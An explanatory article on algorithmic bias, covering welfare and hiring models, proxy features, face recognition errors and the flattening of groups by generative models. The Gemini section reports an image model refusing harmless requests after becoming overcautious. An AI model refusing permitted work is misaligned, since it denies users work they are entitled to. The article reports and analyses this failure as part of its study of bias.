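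To find out who received high scores, Lighthouse Reports changed one characteristic for everyone in the data and left the rest alone. People were about 2.2 times as likely to cross the high-risk threshold when their Dutch was listed as poor rather than good, and 1.25 times as likely when they were listed as women rather than men. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to cross the threshold as a profile with the opposite characteristics.

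The city withheld the fraud labels for privacy reasons, so Lighthouse Reports could not check whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often. But there are other reasons to distrust the scores. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. Age affected the scores more than any other factor, with young people rated riskier, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27.

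Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021. It also concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. Amsterdam later tried to avoid such problems in its own welfare model, Smart Check.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon had also tried to repair a model by editing its inputs. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that a team began building software in 2014 that gave job applicants one to five stars. The team trained 500 models, each for one job type and location, on some 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. The CVs covered ten years and came mostly from men.

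By 2015 Amazon had found that its software was biased against women when rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs. The software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon made the models neutral to these terms, but could not be sure that other terms wouldn't have the same effect. The models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs, and the software often recommended unqualified people. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

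It is unclear how many women this affected. Dastin's anonymous sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had seen its recommendations.

The cause is also uncertain, because Dastin does not say exactly what label the models learned to predict. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that software that looks for CVs like the old ones will almost certainly reproduce the existing workforce. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) offers another explanation. If a model lacks information about a relevant skill that is more common in one gender, gendered words can become a proxy for that skill, even when the labels are fair.

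Researchers found signs of this in a model that predicted admissions officers' scores for a master's programme, on a scale from 4 to 20. The model rated applications 0.64 points lower when they changed the signs of gender from female to male. The difference almost disappeared once the model had more information, such as details of past academic performance. Deciding which explanation fits Amazon's tool would require the company's data.

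### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

The health algorithm did not use race, and Amazon removed the gendered terms it had noticed. Race and gender are protected attributes, meaning the law restricts discrimination based on them. Deleting these attributes often fails to prevent bias because other features, such as career breaks in the hiring example, can together contain the same information, even if each reveals only a little. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this "redundant encoding".

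Suppose a city's residents belong to two equally large groups, A and B. The city's records leave out each person's group but show whether they rent a home, live north of the river and left school early. Each fact is true of 70% of group A and 30% of group B, and within each group the three facts are unrelated. A guess at someone's group based on one fact would be right 70% of the time. But all three facts are true of 34.3% of group A (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and only 2.7% of group B (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so someone who fits all three has a 93% chance of being in group A (34.3 / (34.3 + 2.7) = 0.93).

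Now suppose both groups break welfare rules equally often, but biased investigations recorded fraud for 30% of A and 10% of B. The three facts have nothing to do with fraud, but a model that predicts the records as well as possible still uses these facts because they help predict who belongs to A. It gives each person a score of 10% plus 20 percentage points times their chance of belonging to A.

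| Facts that are true | Share of A | Share of B | Chance of belonging to A | Predicted chance of a fraud label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 2.7% | 93% | 28.5% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 18.9% | 70% | 24.0% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 44.1% | 30% | 16.0% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 34.3% | 7% | 11.5% |

The average score is 23.7% for group A and 16.3% for group B. The model has reproduced 7.4 points of the false 20-point gap, although it has no record of anyone's group. With one such fact, it would reproduce 3.2 points, and with eleven, it would reproduce 15.2. Real features overlap, so each adds less than in this example, but Rotterdam's model had 315 of them.

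Isley and colleagues prove a similar rule for label bias that depends only on a person's group:

bias that the model inherits = (size of the bias in the labels) × (how strongly the features reveal the group)

The researchers tested the rule on 1,112 applications to the master's programme. Treating the officers' scores as the truth, they raised men's scores by an average of one point and lowered women's by the same amount, creating a two-point bias. They left out applicants' recorded gender, but gave the model numerical versions of their CVs, essays, transcripts and reference letters. Changing the signs of gender in these documents from female to male raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91. The rule therefore implies that the model inherits 2 × 0.91 = 1.82 of the two points. When they raised men's scores and lowered women's by 2.5 points each, almost no women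 remained in the top 20%.

Isley and colleagues also removed names, pronouns, titles and other obvious signs of gender. Given one man's and one woman's application, a model still correctly identified which was which 81.3% of the time, down from 99.6%.

Biased labels and strong proxies are most harmful together because the rule multiplies two quantities. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, found this pattern in experiments on seven datasets. They changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for disadvantaged people, varied the strength of the proxies and removed disadvantaged people from the training data, then tested the models on unaltered data. Label bias combined with proxies could do far more harm than leaving disadvantaged people out of the training data.

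Removing every proxy is rarely practical because, as *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* points out, developers cannot always foresee which combinations of features will reveal a person's group. They can instead use a statistical method that removes all information about gender from the features. But Isley and colleagues show that the model must then select men and women in proportion to their numbers among applicants, even if one group is better qualified.

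Deleting the attribute also makes discrimination harder to detect. US law bars lenders from using race in consumer lending models, according to *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021), and a popular substitute for the missing data is to estimate race from a person's surname and location. These estimates contain errors. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites some studies in which the estimates overstated racial disparities and others in which they understated them.

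### When a better label exists

Obermeyer and colleagues argue that developers can fix label bias by choosing a better label, without any special fairness method. Their 84% reduction in bias supports this, but health was a favourable case because the records already included diagnoses and test results. But Ceccon and colleagues note that poor care leads to missed diagnoses, so a count of recorded illnesses can still understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

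Random checks would provide better labels for welfare fraud because suspicion would not affect whom the city investigates. Rotterdam already carried out some, but about four in five of the people checked had broken no rules, so collecting enough labels this way would put many innocent people through an investigation. The labels could also still be biased, because investigators might search some homes more thoroughly than others.

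Some decisions have no good label. An employer sees how well people perform only if it hires them, and its staff may disagree about what good performance means. Court risk tools have to rely on arrests, an unreliable measure of crime that becomes even less reliable if a system's predictions influence where police patrol. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes checking whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts a sensitive attribute such as race. This check could expose a bad model, but it would not supply the missing label.

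Isley and colleagues therefore keep the biased label and restrict the features. With admissions staff, they wrote 396 criteria on subjects such as coursework, grades and work experience, and had a language model score every application on each one. A model trained on these scores showed almost no bias when the researchers changed the signs of an applicant's gender. It also selected better-qualified classes than any other method they compared, no matter how much bias they added to the labels. But the test favoured this approach, because the researchers had based the criteria on the programme's own admissions process, which also produced the "true" scores.

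The method also gives less protection when a bias favours a listed criterion. In another simulation, the researchers added a bonus to the scores of applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The model still passed the test in which signs of gender were changed, but the quality of the selected class fell as the bonus grew.

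## How averaging and simple rules hurt groups that differ from the majority

Even a model with correct labels can serve a group badly if it gives different people the same answer. Suppose a quantity has the true value 10 for 90% of people and 20 for the other 10%, and a model must give everyone one estimate, c. Developers often set the penalty for an error as its square, so training looks for the c that minimises:

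average loss = 0.9 × (c − 10)² + 0.1 × (c − 20)²

The average loss is lowest at c = 11, the average of all the true values. This estimate is wrong by 1 for the majority and by 9 for the minority. An estimate of 15 would be wrong by 5 for everyone, but its average loss would be 25 instead of 9. Using the absolute size of each error instead of its square makes the imbalance worse, because the best estimate is then 10, which is exactly right for the majority and wrong by 10 for the minority.

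A model that can tell the two groups apart could give each its own estimate. But it may have too few examples of the smaller group to do so, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. Or its developers may have fitted one pattern to groups whose patterns differ, which they call aggregation bias. Collecting more data can fix only the first problem.

### Too few examples

Even a random sample contains few members of a small group. If the group makes up 5% of the population, a sample of 1,000 people has about 50 of its members and 950 others. The uncertainty of an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of people sampled, so if both groups vary equally, the small group's average is √(950/50) ≈ 4.4 times as uncertain.

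Many datasets are also more lopsided than the population. Image software trained on the mostly Western photographs in ImageNet was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India, according to research that Suresh and Guttag cite.

The best-known evidence of this problem comes from programs that analyze faces. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used a dermatologists' scale of skin types to classify the people in two standard sets of test photographs, and found that 79.6% of the people in one set and 86.2% in the other were lighter-skinned. The study also tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data is the likely cause, but the study did not examine the companies'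 training data.

Face recognition is a different task, in which software judges whether two photographs show the same person. *FRTE Demographics*, which summarises continuing tests by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two kinds of error. Software often fails to match two photographs of one person because of bad lighting or a badly angled camera. But it can wrongly match two different people even when the photographs are good, if it gives higher similarity scores to strangers from one group than to strangers from another. Too few training images of a group can cause these higher scores.

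Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps between demographic groups persist in the latest NIST results. These gaps can look large or small depending on the measure. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that false positive rates are often more than 100 times as high for the worst-served group as for the best-served, while absolute differences are often below 1%.

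A tiny absolute difference in error rates can matter when police search a large database. Suppose software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million in one group and one in 10,000 in another, a difference of less than 0.01 percentage points. If it compares a face with 10,000 strangers from the same group, and each comparison is independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1% in the first group and 63% in the second. NIST cautions that some search software works differently and needs separate tests.

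Britain has run such tests on the software that police use to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Police make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results of 3,914 searches for people who were absent from a test database of about 180,000 photographs. At a match threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men but 9.9% for Black women, a difference that the combined figure does not show.

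Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match, but the software found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database, compared with 99.9% without a threshold. At 0.9, it found 98% of the Asian people, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. The test database had roughly equal numbers of men and women from each of the three groups, so its make-up can't explain the gaps. The test does not show whether the software's training data were as balanced.

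Large gaps are not inevitable. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police were using version 5.5 of the software when version 5.9 was already available. A companion Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the planned replacement, from Idemia, can search accurately at settings with no significant differences between groups. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* also found no significant differences at two of the three thresholds it considered for a live system. When NIST tested search algorithms in 2019, the most equitable were also among the most accurate.

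But the people who choose the software may have other priorities. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased one. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that police inspectors warned in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead.

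Police can arrest the wrong person when face recognition software makes a false match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, one of those arrested, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

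### One model for groups with different patterns

A model can predict poorly for a group even when its training data includes many examples from that group. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with HbA1c, a blood marker that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months and is used to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Studies suggest that HbA1c levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between men and women. Complications of diabetes also differ between ethnic groups, so the same reading may imply different risks for different patients.

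In a hypothetical example, 10% of patients in group A and 20% in group B develop a complication after the same HbA1c reading. If the groups are equally large, a model that uses only the reading predicts a 15% risk for everyone, which is too high for group A and too low for group B. Collecting ten times as many records would make the 15% estimate more precise but would not correct either error. If group A supplied 90% of the records, the model would predict 11%, which is nearly right for group A but little more than half the true risk for group B.

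The solution is to allow the same reading to produce different predictions for different groups. Suresh and Guttag recommend fitting linked models, which share some of what they learn while still allowing for group differences. Leaving patients' ethnicity or gender out of the model's inputs would not solve the problem, and could make this solution impossible.

However, using a separate pattern for each group means that each pattern is based on fewer examples. Ethnicity may also be a crude proxy for some unmeasured difference between patients. If so, a model for each ethnic group still averages over people who need different predictions.

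### Why simple rules can be improved

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, analyse this loss of detail mathematically. In their model, an organisation such as a college ranks applicants and admits a fixed share from the top. Each applicant has a set of features x and a true value f(x), and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. Applicants with the same features have the same true value, whatever their group. But members of D less often have the features that lead to high values. If A(x) and D(x) are the numbers of applicants with features x in each group, then whenever f(x) > f(x′):

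A(x) / D(x) > A(x′) / D(x′)

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells. People in the same cell share some features but may differ in others, and they all get the same score, the cell's average true value. Dropping a feature creates such cells, and so does a decision tree, which sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by its efficiency, meaning the average true value of the people admitted, and its equity, meaning the share of them who come from group D.

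Suppose a college stops reading essays to simplify admissions. One cell now holds 100 applicants from A and 100 from D who look identical without their essays. Of these, 60 of the A applicants and 30 of the D applicants wrote strong essays. An applicant's true value is 1.0 with a strong essay and 0.5 without one, so the cell's average is (90 × 1.0 + 110 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.725. The table compares five ways to fill 100 places from this cell, with ties broken at random.

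| Ranking | Average true value of those admitted | Share from group D |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 applicants tie | 0.725 | 50% |
| The 30 D applicants with strong essays come first | 0.774 | 59% |
| The 40 A applicants with weak essays come last | 0.781 | 63% |
| All A applicants come before all D applicants | 0.800 | 0% |
| All 90 applicants with strong essays come first | 0.950 | 36% |

Moving the strong D applicants to the front improves both efficiency and equity, and so does moving the weak A applicants to the back. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main theorem is that every simple rule can be improved on both measures in some such way. The improved rule is never worse on either measure, however many people the organisation admits, and is strictly better on both for at least one number of admissions.

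The proof works by finding people whom a rule has misplaced. If a cell contains members of both groups, some of its best applicants belong to D, and their true value is above the cell's average. Giving them their own cell moves them up the ranking, which raises both measures.

The hardest case is a rule in which every cell containing applicants with different true values has only one group in it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some A applicant must have a higher score than a D applicant with identical features. Since their true values are equal, either the A applicant's score is too high or the D applicant's is too low. Correcting the error moves an A applicant down or a D applicant up, which again improves both efficiency and equity.

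A companion theorem shows that when a rule ignores group membership and lumps together people with different true values, splitting its cells by group always improves efficiency and reduces equity. In the example, the average true value is 0.80 for the A applicants and 0.65 for the D applicants, so a college that cared only about quality would admit every A applicant before any D applicant, even the 30 with strong essays. The college has this reason to discriminate only because it dropped the essays. If it had read them, an applicant's group would have added no information about their true value.

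### What the theorems leave open

The main theorem guarantees that some more complex rule is better, but not that the rule using every detail is. Ranking by essay quality gives the highest average value in the table, but it cuts group D's share from 50% to 36%. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a similar case in which ranking people by one feature can admit a larger share of D than ranking them by their true values.

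The better rule may also have to use group membership. Putting the 30 strong D applicants first means preferring them to 60 A applicants whose essays were just as strong. Without knowing who belongs to which group, the college cannot improve both quality and D's share over a random choice, because favouring strong essays reduces D's share and favouring weak ones reduces quality. Where the law forbids using group membership, the theorem's improvement may be unavailable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan answer that the groups need not be legally protected ones, since colleges and employers often take account of disadvantages such as where someone grew up.

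The theorems also assume that the organisation scores each cell by its applicants' true average value, but in practice it has only labels, which may be biased. "Equity" here means only D's share of the places, so a rule can score well on it while treating individual members of D arbitrarily.

Even so, the results apply widely because much simplification is unplanned. Collecting more features costs money, and learning algorithms simplify to avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones. For example, a decision tree usually stops dividing people when another split would leave too few examples in a branch. If the minimum is 50, a group of 40 people can't get its own branch, even if it follows a different pattern from everyone else. A shortage of examples can thus lead to aggregation bias.

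### Statistical discrimination and "ban the box"

Economists had already studied the incentive in the companion theorem. They call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker lacks information about a person and uses the average of that person's group instead. An employer can discriminate this way without disliking the group.

"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, often to reduce unemployment among Black men, who are more likely to have a record. Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. The fictitious applicants were young men with typically white or Black names, and some had criminal records.

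Before the change, white applicants received about 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants from the employers the laws affected. Agan and Starr found that this gap grew to 45% afterward. Employers that asked about criminal records were 62% more likely to call back an applicant without one. Once they could no longer ask, many seem to have used race to guess who had one, which would hurt Black men with no record most.

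The companion theorem predicts this result when an employer drops a feature that is more common in one group. But callbacks do not show an employer's reasons. The theorem also assumes that decision-makers know the true average for each group, whereas real employers may guess inaccurately, for example by exaggerating the difference between groups.

Employment data show a similar pattern. The economist Jennifer Doleac found that Black and Hispanic men without college degrees were significantly less likely to have a job after "ban the box" than before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination*. In a research brief, Agan and Starr conclude that the policy alone is counterproductive for reducing racial disparity in employment. They suggest combining it with better enforcement of discrimination law, or with tax credits for hiring people with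 records. Their conclusion doesn't settle whether the laws help people with records.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their argument to stereotypes. People think in categories such as "red cars", which, like cells, specify some features (type and colour) and leave others open (age, size and maker). A stereotype likewise treats distinguishable people as alike. They argue that a stereotype can do harm even if it is accurate on average, because it hides the above-average members of a disadvantaged group. Many stereotypes are also false, including some that language models reproduce, and the theorems do not cover the additional harm this causes.

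### The case for simple rules

Many researchers nevertheless favour simple rules because people can inspect them, while a complicated system such as Rotterdam's welfare model is much harder to check. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that simple rules may be easier to check for unfairness and that more people may be able to help write them. European data protection law also gives some support to the idea that people should get an explanation of automated decisions about them.

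Simple rules have another advantage when the labels are biased. In the earlier example of false fraud records, the model reproduced more of the false gap as it gained more facts that partly revealed people's group. The extra detail improved its predictions of the records but made it treat the groups less fairly. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result is consistent with this because it concerns extra detail that improves predictions of the true value.

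The choice of features therefore matters more than their number. An essay can show ability that an applicant's grades miss, whereas a postcode may mostly indicate ethnicity. Isley and colleagues' list of admissions criteria was long, but it largely kept the gender bias in the labels out of the model.

A readable rule also makes it easier to find the people it misjudges. An organisation can list the rule's cells, sample people from each and collect more information about them. If some people turn out to be much better than their score suggests, the organisation can look for a feature that sets them apart. In the hiring example, one such feature was the reason for a career break, and recording it narrowed the gap between men and women without using gender.

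## How generative models flatten groups and opinions

A model that must give everyone the same estimate has to compromise, but a generative model, which produces text or images, can give a different answer each time. Asked for 100 pictures of a nurse, it could draw 100 quite different people. Yet the results tend to cluster around the typical case.

Comparing averages can miss this problem. Suppose 100 members of a group rate a policy from 1 to 5, and 20 of them choose each number. The mean rating is 3. The variance, which measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, is 2. A model then simulates a member of the group 100 times and produces a rating of 3 in 80 cases, 2 in ten and 4 in ten. Its mean is also 3, but its variance is only 0.2, and it never produces the extreme ratings, 1 and 5, that 40 members chose.

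### Why models favour the typical case

Language models first go through likelihood training, in which the penalty for each word is −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If 70% of writers continue a sentence with "yes" and 30% with "no", and q is the probability the model gives to "yes", then:

average loss = −0.7 × log(q) − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, so a model that learns perfectly gives the minority answer at its true share. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that likelihood training flattens groups because it rewards the more likely output. The formula doesn't support this for a perfect learner, but the training text can still portray a group narrowly. People seldom mention their own race or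 disability when they write, so outsiders may produce much of the text that names a group, and they may describe it more uniformly than its members would.

Preference tuning puts more direct pressure on minority answers. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what happens when raters disagree. If a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the ideal result of standard tuning is:

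odds of A after tuning = (odds of A before tuning) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here β sets the penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. Developers typically choose a value between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to at least the tenth power. The table shows how often the tuned model would give answer A if both answers were equally likely before tuning.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
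|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% |

Real training may not reach this ideal. But raters also tend to prefer text to which the untuned model already gives a high probability, even when the answers are equally correct, according to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Typical answers therefore start with an advantage, which tuning multiplies. When a user runs the model, a low temperature setting removes more of the variety by making the model pick less probable words less often.

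Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, may narrow answers more than preference tuning does. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, with prompts such as "Name a tree". After likelihood training, 23% of its answers matched the most common answer among 105 other models. That share rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning and to 58% after preference tuning. Part of the rise to 54% came from the model learning to answer the question at all.

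The example answers used in training also affect how varied a model's output is. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared related models across 15 tasks and found that the same tuning method preserved different amounts of variety depending on the training data.

### Language models in place of human participants

Some researchers and companies use language models in place of people in surveys and product tests. Wang and colleagues examined whether models can represent the people they replace. They recruited 3,200 participants, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. They told four models to answer from the perspective of each identity, and collected 100 answers per question from each model and each human group. The questions were open-ended, such as "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?"

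All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly all of the four measures of variety. When answers were sorted into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. This comparison was not quite even, because people classified their own answers while GPT-3.5 classified the models', but the models' answers were also less varied on measures that compared the texts directly. One of the four models had not gone through the usual alignment training, which suggests that preference tuning is not the only cause of the reduced variety.

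In their answers about being non-binary, the models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, as if everyone experienced this the same way. One human participant instead explained that they used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about who "qualifies" as non-binary in other people's eyes.

Wang and colleagues also asked people to imitate members of groups they didn't belong to. On the question about life in America, they made 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures for each of the four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision and discussed immigration, it mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. The effect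 nearly disappeared on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

### Simulated survey answers

These models date from 2023, and their free-form answers may be hard to compare. Surveys with fixed answer options allow a cleaner test. In the strictest one, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) registered their predictions before the real survey began, so the model could not have memorised the results. They gave GPT-4.1 the demographic profile and 258 earlier answers of each of 1,271 people in the Baltimore area, then had it answer 22 new questions as each person. Later, 1,161 residents answered the same questions.

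The median error in the mean answer was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the simulated people's answers varied less than the real people's, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10. The researchers set the model's temperature low, at 0.3, which may explain some of the difference. Some of the means were also inaccurate. The model predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past day, but the true figure was 37.5%.

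A loss of variety within groups can also make the groups look more different from each other. A common way to measure how much a group matters is:

share explained by group = (variance between the group averages) / (total variance)

Suppose two equally large political groups have average ratings of 2.8 and 3.2. The variance between the averages is 0.04. If the variance within each group is 1.96, the total is 2.00 and politics explains 2% of it. If a model keeps both averages but cuts the variance within each group to 0.16, the total falls to 0.20 and politics explains 20% of it, which makes politics look ten times as important.

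Real models distort the averages too. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared simulated answers from four models with two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. The models exaggerated gaps between groups two- to fourfold. A company that used the simulations to decide which group to target would choose the wrong one in 50% to 72% of cases. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

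Such errors affect some opinions more than others. Studies find AI worse at representing Republican views than Democratic ones, according to Pew Research Center, which has experimented with simulated respondents but doesn't use them in its reports. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested 18 models on policy opinions and found that their results were weak for subgroups and severely sensitive to prompt wording.

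One likely reason for the flattening is that a demographic profile contains little information about a person. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes that the model cannot distinguish people with identical profiles. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested whether more information helps in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave them surveys. A revised version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the participants' answers to other questions.

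| | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the person's own | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (same person two weeks later) |
| Spread of answers (standard deviation, relative to people) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Given only demographics, the model did barely better than always guessing the most common answer, which was right 59.3% of the time. Adding interviews and surveys restored more than half of the missing variation, but the model still made even people with long transcripts look more alike, and more predictable from their politics, than they really were.

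### Sameness across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models converge on the same answers. If they are right, using several models helps less than it would if each flattened people in its own way. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and studied more than 70 models on 100 of them. The average cosine similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

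Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarities lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.11. But two answers to the same request have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a style. About 20% to 32% of these pairs with different ideas exceed 0.8, the threshold for convergence, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The effect is real but smaller than it first appeared.

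Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that models overuse the river as a metaphor for time. It appeared in 80.5% of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how often they do so now. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for comparison, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

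Parikh's one-word prompts avoid both problems, because exact words are easy to match and psychologists had already recorded people's answers. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers to "Name a tree", but only 31% of people's first answers. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. The comparison is imperfect, since the people were American students from around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could. Countries were an exception to the pattern, as 66% of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and favoured countries such as Japan and France.

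The result suggests that asking three assistants instead of one may add little variety, although a bias toward oaks is harmless and one-word answers don't measure opinions.

### Google's Gemini images

Image models have similar biases, such as drawing doctors as men and nurses as women. Google tried to correct for this in the image generator that it added to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Within weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people, as Gizmodo (2024) reported. Google then paused the generation of all images of people.

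Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players may not want to see only one ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan attributed the refusals to a separate fault, saying the model had become too cautious and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

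The correction replaced one oversimplification with another. A single rule about diversity, like a single stereotype, ignores that the right mix of people depends on the request. The right mix for German soldiers of the 1940s, for example, is very different from the right mix for today's football players.

*Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) introduced a test that penalises image models for too much diversity as well as too little. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that supplying historical facts along with the instruction to be diverse improved the accuracy of the racial groups in historical scenes by more than 22%.

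### Restoring variety

The simplest way to get more variety from a language model is to change the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that a name such as "Darnell Pierre" often produced answers closer to those of Black participants than the label "Black man" did. Another method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This makes sense because, according to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), models describe a group's range of opinions better than they simulate it. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling worked about as well as simply asking for many answers at once.

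Some of the added variety is superficial. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The wording became much more varied, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit instead of any fruit, they named 12 kinds rather than four, but 44% of the answers were "durian". In Wang and colleagues' test, raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made it write nonsense, and its output was still less varied than human writing on three of the four measures.

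Developers can also change the tuning. Standard tuning uses a single number, β, to control both the reward for variety and the penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. Slocum and colleagues separated the two. In theory, the right setting makes the model's answers match the raters' split, so an 80/20 preference stays 80/20. In tests on a small model, the method produced more varied stories with less damage to quality than a higher temperature did. But quality still fell when they increased variety too much, so they recommend a middle setting.

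A full match is not always desirable. Raters sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake, and favouring the majority then filters out errors. Everyone who asks for the boiling point of water should get the same answer. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) therefore proposes adding variety only for tasks that benefit from it. A typical answer may suit someone who wants a quick suggestion, but it misleads a researcher who wants to know how much people disagree.

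### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models are not consistently more varied than older ones. In Park and colleagues' study, the older GPT-4o lost little of the spread when it had only demographics, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 lost 30%. Parikh found that successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave the common answer more often, while some recent Claude models moved away from it. Among models of similar size, he found no clear trend across companies. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer models use less varied grammar and vocabulary than older ones, while the variety in human news writing has stayed stable.

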